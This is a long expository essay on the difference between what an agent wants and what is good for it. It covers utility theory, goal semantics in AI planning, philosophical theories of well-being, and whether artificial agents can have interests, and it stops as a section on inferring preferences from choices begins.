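# Goals and interests in decision analysis: what an agent wants and what is good for it

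## What goals, preferences and interests are

An agent is anything that chooses and acts, usually a person. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants and is disposed to pursue. An interest is something good for the agent, whether or not the agent wants it or knows of it. Goals and interests often coincide, and in everyday speech people treat them as the same thing. Decision analysis, the discipline of laying out a choice so that someone can make it well, usually begins with what people say they want, which is not always good for them.

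An example from qualitative decision theory, a branch of AI research that tries to handle choices without exact numbers, shows the gap. A man called Aethelred sees a financial planner. He is restless at work, more timid about financial risk than when he was younger, and unsure about the markets. He is also increasingly uneasy about his health, which is one reason he would like to stop early. He sums all this up as "I want to retire at age 60." The planner works through some scenarios based on this goal, and Aethelred dislikes every one. He picked 60 arbitrarily, and his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits turn out to be much stronger than his reasons for leaving. The planner also mentions that a large share of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied too. Aethelred decides to put the question off for at least five years and try to get more out of his job in the meantime.

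Aethelred's stated goal is to retire at 60. The preferences behind it rank one option above another, such as a safe investment above a risky one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference is subjective, meaning that it belongs to someone, and comparative, so "health is good" does not express one. A preference also differs from a choice. *Rationality, preferences and utility theory* treats preferences as mental states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. This fits Aethelred, who changed his plan partly because of a new belief about early retirees.

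His interests, by contrast, are his health, enough money for old age, and working days that he does not dread. Together they make up his well-being, which is how well his life goes for him. The words "for him" distinguish well-being from other kinds of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for other people, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question.

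Aethelred came in worried about his health, but he and the planner never returned to the subject, and nobody found out whether five more years of work would harm him. The planner did move him toward an informed preference, which is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The planner also left the decision to Aethelred, who is the planner's principal, meaning the person on whose behalf an adviser, trustee or artificial agent acts. If the planner had locked away his savings until he turned 65 to protect him, that would have been paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

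Wanting something and benefiting from it are separate facts, so they can combine in four ways.

| | In the agent's interest | Not in the agent's interest |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent pursues it** | Having a tooth filled now to avoid worse pain later | Another evening alone in bed, for a depressed person who would gain more from seeing friends |
| **The agent does not pursue it** | A medical check-up, for someone who has stopped caring about health | Paying the same electricity bill twice |

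The example of the depressed person comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). The person knows that going out would be better for him, but he doesn't see why that should matter, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. So someone can belong in the top-right cell without being mistaken about the facts.

Some cases are harder to place. Darwall describes providing things for his children that will benefit them, if ever, only decades after his death. He thinks this well worth doing, and thinks the benefit to himself is no measure of its worth. If valuing a thing were the same as benefiting from it, he argues, self-sacrifice would be impossible except through weakness of will. The legal philosopher Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, would move at least some such parents to the top-left cell. On his account, a desire for someone else's good can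 become so strong, durable and stable that the other person's good becomes an interest of one's own, so whoever maims a child thereby harms the loving parent. Wants and interests still differ on this account. Football fans who have no bet on the match may want a win intensely, but most of them have nothing at stake, and health is good even for people who do not want it. Both accounts leave room for all four cells but place some cases differently, and which account is right depends on the theory of well-being behind it.

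Feinberg's word "stake" suggests another sense of "interest" that is easy to confuse with the one defined here. In legal usage, a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. A defendant has an interest in the verdict whichever way it goes, though only an acquittal may be *in* his interest. People are also "interested in" volcanoes, meaning that they are curious about them, which need not benefit them. Negotiators use "interest" for the aim behind a bargaining position, such as a wish for steady income behind a demand for a longer contract. This is closer to the sense defined here, but such an aim may still be something the person merely wants.

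### Interests that the agent does not recognise

An interest is known if the agent recognises it as an interest, as the depressed person does, and unknown otherwise. An agent may fail to recognise an interest because of an oversight, a missing fact, or values that have yet to form.

The simplest case is an oversight, where a person leaves an interest out of a stated goal. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI shopping agent to "Buy a reliable laptop for work". The agent may buy the cheapest machine with decent reviews and ignore what the user didn't mention, such as weight. A commuter who will carry the laptop every day has an interest in a light one, and would say so at once if asked.

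Asking people what they want does not help when they lack a relevant fact. Suppose, though the story does not say so, that Aethelred's uneasiness comes from an undiagnosed heart condition. He then has an interest in seeing a cardiologist soon. Even a thorough interview about his preferences would not reveal this interest, because he does not know about the condition, but a medical test might.

Children are the cases in which values have not yet formed. The philosopher Stanley Benn, whom Feinberg quotes, held that it can be in a child's interest to go without something he wants, so that he does not grow into a person who habitually wants the wrong things. Feinberg replies that a parent who teaches a child to care about good character creates a new want and, with it, a new interest. Before that, he thinks, good character is not directly in the child's interest, though it may help the child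 get other things. On Benn's view the interest already exists and the child can't see it, whereas on Feinberg's there is not yet anything to know, so "unknown" is not quite the right word. On either view, a reminder or a test won't settle what the child's interests will be.

The same mixture appears in work on AI assistants. *Agentic Web* (2025) argues that an assistant cannot simply ask a user for a complete utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) and must help the user discover, construct and refine preferences over time. With a good question, an assistant can discover that the commuter cares about weight. But when it helps construct a preference, it influences what the user comes to want, so the user's later approval is weaker evidence that the assistant got it right. *Agentic Web* also notes that people answer more easily and accurately about situations they are in or have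 recently been in, which is a problem for decisions like retirement that most people make once.

### What a utility number measures

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Each possible outcome *o* gets a number, its utility *U(o)*. To score an act *A*, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total:

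$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

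In *Utility*, Broome (1991) quotes Jeremy Bentham, for whom utility was the property by which an object tends to "produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". On that reading, utility numbers describe interests. Later economists gave up on measuring pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure it and that social scientists should keep to rankings. Preference became the basic notion, and utility became a number that represents preferences, so one thing has more utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. A number of this kind is a choice utility. Higher numbers match what the agent chooses, but they need not measure benefit.

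The meaning of "utility" changed, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks this has done real damage. Economists define utility through preference, then use it in formulas for social welfare, where it has to represent how well people are doing. That step is sound only if a thing is better for a person exactly when the person prefers it, and the depressed person in bed is a counterexample. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, similarly complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually does. Sen proposed using several rankings for each person, one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for the person's commitments, which can require acting against both.

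Even if someone always prefers what is better for her, her utilities may not measure how much good things do her, because they can also reflect her caution about risk. Broome supposes that the goodness of a day is just the number of hours spent on some activity, and compares one hour for certain with an even chance of two hours or none. The average is an hour either way, but plenty of people would reasonably take the certain hour. One way to represent that choice is to let utility be the square root of the hours, so that 0, 1 and 2 hours get 0, 1 and about 1.41. The gamble then has an expected utility of about 0.71, compared with 1 for the certain hour. If these numbers measured benefit, the second hour would do her less than half as much good as the first, but by assumption it does her exactly as much.

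Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that the usual utility scale is convenient for describing choices under risk but has nothing to do with welfare. One could square everybody's utilities and say that people maximise the expected square root of the new number, and their behaviour would be the same. John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome finds that argument weak because it rests on the word "utility" itself, though he adds that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better one. So the link between choice utility and well-being may be defensible, but it needs an argument beyond the definition of utility.

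### Goals as conditions to make true

AI planning, the design of programs that work out sequences of actions, mostly used goals instead of utilities. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, describe the usual approach, in which a goal is a condition that divides all possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The planner searches for actions that lead to a state that satisfies the goal. Unlike a utility function, a goal of this kind does not grade the states within each group.

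Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that meet the goal may differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel. Some of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than going without bananas, but a planner that considers only whether the goal is met cannot identify them. It also has no basis for choosing what to do when no plan will meet the goal. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, describes a robot ordered to bring two parts to a location by 5 p.m. If it cannot find one of them, the goal alone gives it no reason to deliver the other or look for a substitute.

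Wellman and Doyle's repair is to define goals by way of preferences. A condition γ counts as a goal if the agent likes an outcome with γ at least as well as the matching outcome without it, *all else being equal*. In symbols, for every way *w* that the rest of the world might be,

$$(\gamma, w) \succsim (\neg\gamma, w)$$

where ≿ means "is at least as desirable as". Wearing a raincoat fails this test, because people prefer to wear one when they are out in the rain and prefer not to when they aren't. Being dry is the deeper aim. Decision analysts would call the raincoat a means objective, which matters only because it helps to achieve something else. A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand, and for someone choosing what to wear, being dry may be one.

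Because of the "all else being equal" clause, reaching a goal need not raise expected utility. Aethelred might well like to stop work at 60 if his salary and benefits continued. He disliked every scenario the planner showed him because they would stop.

Planning programs still use goals because goals narrow the search and make it easy to check whether the program has finished. Autonomous systems use them too. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, such as a car's destination, from invariant goals, which are constraints the system must maintain throughout, such as safety rules. The car needs both, since safety rules do not get the passenger anywhere and a destination does not rule out dangerous driving.

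A full preference ordering would give such a machine much more information than a list of conditions, but it would still only describe what somebody wants. Boutilier's paper opens with the idea that people may expect an artificial agent to serve its user's best interests once the user has told it what he wants, and then builds its logic on the user's preferences. In one example, the user prefers coffee, prefers tea if the coffee urn is empty and there will be a delay, but prefers coffee despite the wait if it is late at night. The logic handles all these preferences without representing whether coffee late at night is good for the user.

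## Philosophical arguments about what is good for an agent

Whether late-night coffee is good for Boutilier's user depends on what makes anything good for anyone, which philosophers have disputed since Plato. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted their answers into three kinds. Hedonists think a life goes best for a person when it is happiest. Desire theorists think it goes best when it fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

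The three theories mostly agree about ordinary lives, because people tend to want friends, health and knowledge and to enjoy having them. The theories disagree in unusual cases, which is why the literature discusses so many such cases. These cases are worth studying because each theory sets a different limit on how far a person's goals can differ from his interests.

### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, a person's goals can differ widely from his interests, since he can want almost anything, but only the resulting feelings make his life better or worse. If a man wants above all to finish a novel, but the writing makes him miserable and the finished book brings him no joy, finishing it was not in his interest.

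The gap between hedonism and preference-based theories narrows once the hedonist has to explain what pleasure is. Parfit compares quenching a fierce thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and he finds no single feeling in all of them. He thinks their common feature is that people want these experiences while having them. Under what he calls preference-hedonism, the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think clearly in agony than be happy and muddled. This choice made his life worse by Bentham's measure but better according to preference-hedonism.

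Both versions face an objection from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user whatever experiences she values most, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she is on it. If only experiences count, plugging in for life is in her interest, but Nozick thought it would be a terrible mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists should admit that the example is compelling and then explain it away. People who pursue pleasure directly get less of it, so believing that novels matter for their own sake may bring more pleasure. This reply weakens Nozick's intuition as evidence against hedonism but doesn't provide evidence for hedonism.

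### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists think the experience machine supports their view. A user who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants on the machine, because she only seems to write one. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the standard theory treats a desire as fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, whatever the person feels about it. Much of the theory's appeal comes from the thought that a person cannot benefit from being given things she cares nothing about. Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

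If the desires in question are the ones people actually have, goals and interests can differ only slightly, when desires compete. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it fulfils one desire and frustrates many others, such as his desires not to be sick and to go on a hike. He concludes that the slice is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered. The theory can also explain why Aethelred, who might have a heart condition, has an interest in seeing a cardiologist whether he knows it or not, because he wants to stay alive. When people in surveys choose what they expect to make them less happy, an actual-desire theorist can answer that they wanted something besides happiness.

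To compare whole lives, the theorist has to combine desires somehow, and the obvious way is to add them up. If $s_d$ is the strength of desire $d$, a life's score is

$$W = \sum_{d \text{ fulfilled}} s_d \;-\; \sum_{d \text{ unfulfilled}} s_d$$

Parfit has a well-known objection to measuring how well off someone is by adding the strengths of her fulfilled desires and subtracting those of her unfulfilled ones. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug that will make her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though going without would soon hurt badly, and she will always have enough of the drug. Suppose that her desire not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000 and each morning's craving a strength of 10. Becoming an addict turns the first desire from fulfilled to unfulfilled, which lowers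 her total by 2,000, and the fulfilled cravings make up the loss after 200 mornings. The formula therefore implies that she is better off as an addict from then on, which almost nobody believes.

Parfit objects to a desire theory that ignores desires a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop and would also prefer not to have this desire, so the theory implies that pain cannot be bad for her. He prefers to count only global desires, which concern a life as a whole or a large part of it, and the addict's global desire is to be free of the drug. But a person can form a global desire in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who may stay on as a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other two lives are like, and he might well have been better off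 outside. Some people, and presumably all animals, have no global desires, yet their lives can still go well or badly.

### Lonnie and his better-informed self

The monk's trouble is ignorance, so many philosophers have turned to informed preference. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the most careful version, using the example of a traveller called Lonnie. Lonnie is abroad, homesick and feeling wretched. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a glass of milk. He is in fact dehydrated, which tourists often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness, but he finds the idea of drinking them distasteful.

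Railton imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the result A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. In Railton's example, Lonnie is dehydrated and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows what milk would do to Lonnie, how much Lonnie would dislike clear fluids, and what will happen if the dehydration continues. He would want himself, in Lonnie's position, to want the clear fluids. Lonnie therefore has an interest in drinking them, and his craving for milk is a poor guide to what is good for him.

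The wording of the question matters, because A+ may not want what A needs. For instance, A+ wants no more information because he already has it all, while A might want a great deal. A+ may also want things that would not benefit A. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarks that he might want caviar if he knew everything about it, but that giving it to him now would do him no favour, because he has not acquired the taste. A sensible A+ who wants caviar for himself could still advise Griffin as he is now to have something else.

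Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would advise as he does. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where an ideally informed observer would put the chance of a certain event at one fifth because the physics, which does not depend on the observer, makes it one fifth. He also thinks that interests explain what happens to people. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Both men do what they want, but Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless because Tad's wants match his interests better, perhaps only by luck.

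On this theory, the more ignorant a person is, the further his goals can be from his interests. Interests still depend on what each person is like, and Railton accepts the awkward consequence that some people may have interests in things that others find repulsive. He also notes that the theory is hard to apply, because giving someone the knowledge needed to reveal his interests may change his psychology. Even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to alter their answers.

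Lonnie's case supports informed preference less than it seems to. He already wants to settle his stomach, and milk would frustrate that want, so an actual-desire theorist can give the same advice. The monk would be a better test, because he may have no present desire that life outside would satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving a person something he would want if fully informed, but does not want now, fulfils no desire of his. A theorist who says that it benefits him anyway has an objective-list theory and uses informed desires only to find out what is on the list.

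David Enoch asks why desire theorists should idealise at all. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge a watch's battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Enoch argues that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for her that does not depend on those desires, which desire theorists deny. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a truer idea of the option she is considering. Someone choosing between ice creams should cleanse her palate between tastings, so that lingering tastes such as toothpaste do not affect her judgement. Her liking still settles which flavour is better for her. This reply seems good but limited, because it justifies telling the monk about gardening but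 not correcting his tastes afterwards.

### Whether one informed viewpoint exists

Comparing whole lives is much harder than comparing milk with water, which takes only a few facts about digestion. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. He accepts the rationale for informed desires but doubts that anyone could have all the information at once.

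Gwern's outline *Against utilitarianism* presents the argument as a series of choices. If the adviser does not live the lives he has to compare, he misses whatever only experience can teach. If he lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives change how he experiences the later ones. After working as a cook, for example, he cannot find out what it is like to be a monk who has never seen the outside world. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he can experience the monk's life as the monk does, but the judgments he makes in different lives may conflict, and it is unclear which should count.

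In a review, Norlin (1995) summarises two related arguments by Connie Rosati. The first is that, to understand how much a tactless person hurts her friends, the adviser must feel for those friends. The actual person may lack that empathy, so she may care no more about his advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order. The second is that some lives make sense only to certain kinds of people. An adviser who fully appreciated both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have to be so changeable that he had no settled personality from which to prefer either one.

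Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information. If the adviser knows as much as the person is capable of knowing, most of the problems disappear. Gwern disputes the premise that the procedure must never err, since no way of judging lives could meet that standard. A commenter on the outline adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, the lives may be incomparable. Railton had already allowed that several options might be equally good. He had also hoped to reach A+ by a long series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. He called it a big "if" whether the order of the changes matters, and in the case of Sobel's remembering adviser it does.

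Another problem, which Heathwood points out, is that a perfectly informed self might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. Stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for the person would solve this but make the theory circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what "good for the person" means. These problems do little to weaken the advice about milk, but they are a strong reason against treating "what you would want if you knew everything" as a definite answer to a question about which career or faith to choose.

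### Strangers, sacrifice and low expectations

Even a well-informed person can have desires about things remote from their own life. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

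Parfit considers counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. On this theory, an exile who never hears from his children is no worse off if one of them dies in an avalanche, but he is worse off if their lives fail because of how he brought them up, since he wanted to be a successful parent. The restriction may exclude too much. Feinberg used football fans as an example of people who usually have nothing at stake, but Heathwood thinks a devoted fan clearly benefits when the team wins, although the desire is about the team. He suggests that the difference is awareness, since the fan knows about the win but Parfit doesn't know that the stranger he wanted to recover has been cured. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* develops this into two conditions, requiring a person to be aware that the thing is so and, at the same moment, that she wants it. Anyone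 who accepts these conditions has to say that a spouse's secret affair does no harm if it stays secret and changes nothing else the person cares about. Some philosophers would rather say that the stranger's cure does benefit Parfit.

Self-sacrifice raises a different problem for desire theories, as Darwall's argument about it suggested. Mark Overvold pointed out that a voluntary and informed act is the one the agent most wants, so on a desire theory it can never be against her best interest. In a variation on the trolley problem, you can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by diverting it onto yourself, and you do so because you most want the five to live. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, answers that your interest lies in the outcome with the most desire fulfilment for you over time, and few of your desires can be fulfilled once you are dead. This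 answer handles the trolley case but fails when the person gives up something small, survives and goes on preferring what she did.

Sen's objection is about people who have learned to want little. Someone who has been poor, sick or dominated for years may stop wanting what she cannot get, and may become fairly cheerful. On an actual-desire theory, her life improves as she gives up those desires. Hedonism has the same problem if she is content. An informed-preference theory helps if she wants little out of ignorance, perhaps because she does not know that her illness is curable. It may not help if she knows what she missed and no longer cares.

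Parfit offers desire theorists a better reply. In his example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* and does not regret missing a party, but he would not have regretted going to the party either. His satisfaction with the evening he had therefore cannot show which evening was better. He proposes comparing how strongly he would want each evening in the life where he has it. By this test, an alternative life can be better even for someone who is glad of the life she chose. The woman who gave up on school may be mildly pleased with her life when she would have been passionate about the one she missed. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends part of this approach, arguing that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it. The reply fails if deprivation has left her with desires just as strong as the ones she lost. A critic who still thinks her worse off must then appeal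 to health or freedom directly. A defender can respond that adapting to what one cannot have is often wise, and that someone who accepts at forty that he will never be a ballet dancer has not necessarily lost anything by it.

### Wanting with and without attraction

Heathwood thinks several of these objections depend on an ambiguity in the word "want". He borrows a story from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling goes to see the man, but with a sinking heart. Nobody forces him to go, so in one sense he wants to go more than he wants the walk, but in another he does not want to go at all.

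Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural. To want something in this sense is to be disposed to try to get it, and the strength of the want shows in what the person would choose. The second sense is genuine attraction, in which the thing appeals to a person, who looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. People can voluntarily do things that do not attract them at all. Heathwood proposes that only desires in the attraction sense bear on well-being. He does not idealise these desires, and he would count desires about other people and moral ideals as long as the attraction is real.

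Heathwood tests the proposal on a case he calls Pig Slice. You and a friend both badly want the last piece of pizza. You say that you are full, your friend eats it, and although your craving lasts all evening, you never wish you had chosen differently. You gave something up, even though your strongest behavioural desire was satisfied. On Heathwood's account, this is because eating the slice appealed to you and seeing your friend eat it did not. He adds that many people would have enjoyed their friend's pleasure and felt guilty about eating the slice themselves, so giving it away may have been better for them too.

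The same distinction explains the cases of Parfit's addict, whose morning doses hold no real appeal, and Warren Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. It also explains when benefits occur. A smoker who resists cigarettes for a month does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, at every moment, but he still has a horrible month. If he then dies of an unrelated aneurysm, his suffering brought him no benefit.

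Heathwood's restriction does less to answer the other objections. A person can be warmly attracted to the idea of a stranger's recovery, so Heathwood still needs something like the awareness condition to handle Parfit's case. A woman who has adapted to a narrow life may find it attractive, so the restriction still counts her desire for it. Darwall's depressed person is a harder case. If nothing appeals to him, going out is in his interest only because seeing his friends would appeal to him once he was with them, or because it would help him enjoy things later. That may be right, but it makes the claim about his interest depend on a prediction of how he would feel.

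Attraction is also harder to measure. Economists like the behavioural sense because choices reveal it, and choice utility records it. Heathwood replies that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of well-being is true. If Heathwood is right, someone observing Gosling's visit to his acquaintance would learn his goals but be misled about his interests.

### Goods that do not depend on wanting

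John Rawls imagined a talented person whose one aim is to count the blades of grass on various lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers to count. An informed-desire theorist has to say that counting may well be the best life for him. Parfit also imagined someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught.

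Objective-list theorists can reject both lives. Parfit mentions knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty as possible goods, and being deceived or losing one's liberty as possible evils. On this view, a person could be fully informed and think clearly, yet want nothing that is good for them. An objective-list theorist might hope that such a person would want the things on the list, but would still disagree with a desire theorist about why those things are good. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while an objective-list theorist thinks they do not want it because it is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second explanation far more natural, since people who want to write a great novel usually want to because they think it is worth doing.

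Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist because they credit people with benefits they neither want nor enjoy. Defenders can reply that an elitist theory could be true, or that the list can include running one's own life, which gives its author a reason to leave people alone. A view about what is good for someone also does not by itself entitle anybody to impose it, so a person could hold a very demanding theory of well-being and still oppose all paternalism. Relying on intuition to write the list is not a special weakness of these theories, since hedonists and desire theorists rely on intuition too.

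Parfit ends with a compromise that he does not fully endorse. On this view, neither knowledge without enjoyment nor enjoyment of worthless things has any value for a person, but knowledge that he strongly wants and enjoys is good for him. This would imply that the grass-counter's life is not good for him, without implying that he would benefit from mathematics he neither wanted nor enjoyed. It would also mean that a person can lack a good either because he pursues the wrong things or because he has the right ones but does not care for them, in which case giving him more of them would not help.

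### Which of the two a rational agent should pursue

According to the self-interest theory of rationality, a person who sees that her goals conflict with her interests should follow her interests. Wikipedia's *Derek Parfit* describes the theory as dominant in Western culture for over two millennia and notes that it is neutral about time. Under the theory, a pain next year matters as much as an equal pain today, so putting off the dentist is irrational if it means more pain later, however little she cares about next year.

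In *Reasons and Persons*, which includes his essay on well-being, Parfit contrasts this with the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve her present aims. The simplest version takes those aims as they are. A second version takes the aims she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. On a third, which Parfit favours, some aims are irrational in themselves and some may be rationally required. As an example of an irrational pattern of concern, he describes a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. The man will choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day.

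Parfit's main argument is that the self-interest theorist holds an unstable middle position. The theorist says a person should give special weight to herself but not to the present moment. When a moralist asks why she should ignore other people's suffering, the theorist answers that it is not hers. But someone who cares only about today can then ask why she should mind pain that is not happening *now*. If it matters who suffers, perhaps it also matters when. Parfit concludes that concern for one's own future has no automatic priority over other things a person may reasonably care about, such as her children or her work. A self-interest theorist can reply that the person choosing will at least feel next year's pain herself, whereas she will not feel a stranger's, and many people find this difference decisive. Parfit spends much of his book arguing that personal identity is not deep enough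 to make it so.

The two theories often recommend the same action, because most people care about their own future. They can recommend different actions for people who don't, or who care more about something else. Parfit describes a writer who works on her books until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she could do that only if she cared less about the books, and then the work would bore her and she would be even less happy than she is now. So even for someone who wants only her own good, aiming at it directly may be a bad policy.

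Sen's "commitment", which he distinguishes from sympathy, is harder for a self-interest theorist to explain. Someone who tries to stop torture partly because hearing about it makes her ill is acting from sympathy, and her own welfare is involved. She is acting from commitment if hearing about it does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it. In the clearest cases of commitment, a person chooses an act that she expects to leave her worse off than another available act.

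Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have picked. The first says the small one, of course, and the second replies that he has got what he wanted. Sen comments that the first boy would have had no reason to complain if he had been acting from sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, while still wanting the large one. An economist who saw him take the small apple might have concluded that he preferred it, when he was actually being polite.

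Commitment is irrational on a strict self-interest theory, but not necessarily on a present-aim theory. Aristotle would have denied any conflict with self-interest, because he thought that acting virtuously always advances one's own good. Tenenbaum, in *Good and Good For*, collects cases that make this hard to believe. Teresa gives up a brilliant career in music to help the poor, and has just broken several bones rescuing children from a cave, with no hope of medical treatment. It would be strange for a friend to congratulate her on how well things were going for her. Matty murders her rich husband, frames another man and retires to a tropical paradise, and it would be just as strange to pity her for her bad luck. Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks that a rational agent aims at what is good, not at what is good for her. On his account, "good for" marks a way in which certain things persistently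 *appear* good to a particular agent.

We can find Teresa reasonable without accepting his whole theory. She knows her interests and has a goal that conflicts with them, and it is difficult to say what fact or inference she has missed. An adviser who corrected her choice for the sake of her own well-being would be addressing a question she had already considered and settled.

### Interests without experience

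The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open the idea that a plant's life can be good for the plant, but Feinberg would have disagreed. In a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and future generations, he argued that interests are made up of wants and aims, which require at least rudimentary awareness. On his view, a plant needs water and a car needs oil, but running out of oil is no misfortune for the car. The interests at stake belong to the people who care about the plant or the car.

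An artificial agent is a harder case than a plant because it can pursue something. Boutilier's robot takes steps to deliver its parts by 5 p.m. and may look for another route when someone blocks the first. A hedonist would say that if the robot feels nothing, it has no interests, whatever it pursues, and missing the deadline is bad only for the people who wanted the parts. A theorist who thinks behavioural desires are enough for interests must say that the robot has an interest in delivering the parts, because such a desire requires only a disposition to bring something about. Quite simple machines would then have interests too. Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on radios is a reason to resist this conclusion, because his disposition is as robust as the robot's, yet it is hard to see what good turning them on does him.

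Heathwood's version sets a higher standard, because the robot would have to find the delivery appealing. He describes attraction as a different way of relating to the thing wanted, rather than a behavioural desire with a feeling added. He also says that there is something it is like to be attracted, so an agent without experience would probably fail his test, though a sophisticated one might fit enough of the description that people would disagree about whether it passed.

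Under Railton's test, an artificial agent could have interests it doesn't know about. A robot that wrongly believes its battery is full might have an interest in recharging, because a fully informed version of it would want it to want to recharge. But the test applies only to agents that have wants, and it does not settle whether a stored objective counts as a want. An objective-list theorist could count knowledge or achievement as good for an agent even if it has no feelings. Someone who accepts Parfit's compromise could do so only if the agent also wanted and enjoyed them. A theorist who thinks that a good life is one that fulfils a thing's nature would need to say what a robot's nature is. If it is the function its designers chose, Feinberg's point about the car applies again.

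According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers assume that one theory of well-being applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. It cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that several leading theories of mind and well-being together imply that some existing AI systems have well-being, possibly without being conscious. Other philosophers prefer separate theories for different kinds of beings, so they could accept everything said about Lonnie and still deny that any of it applies to a machine.

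Designers can also choose what an artificial agent will pursue, which parents can do only to a limited degree. If every fulfilled behavioural desire benefits the agent that has it, an engineer could benefit a machine enormously by giving it an intense desire for a counter to go up by one each second and then leaving the counter running. This case resembles Parfit's example of the addict, except that the desire is fulfilled more often.

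## Formal results on inferring interests from choices

The engineer who gives a machine an intense desire for a rising counter knows what the machine wants because she wrote it down. Nobody has such a record for a person, so economists and computer scientists usually infer what people want from their choices. They have proved a good deal about what this method can recover.

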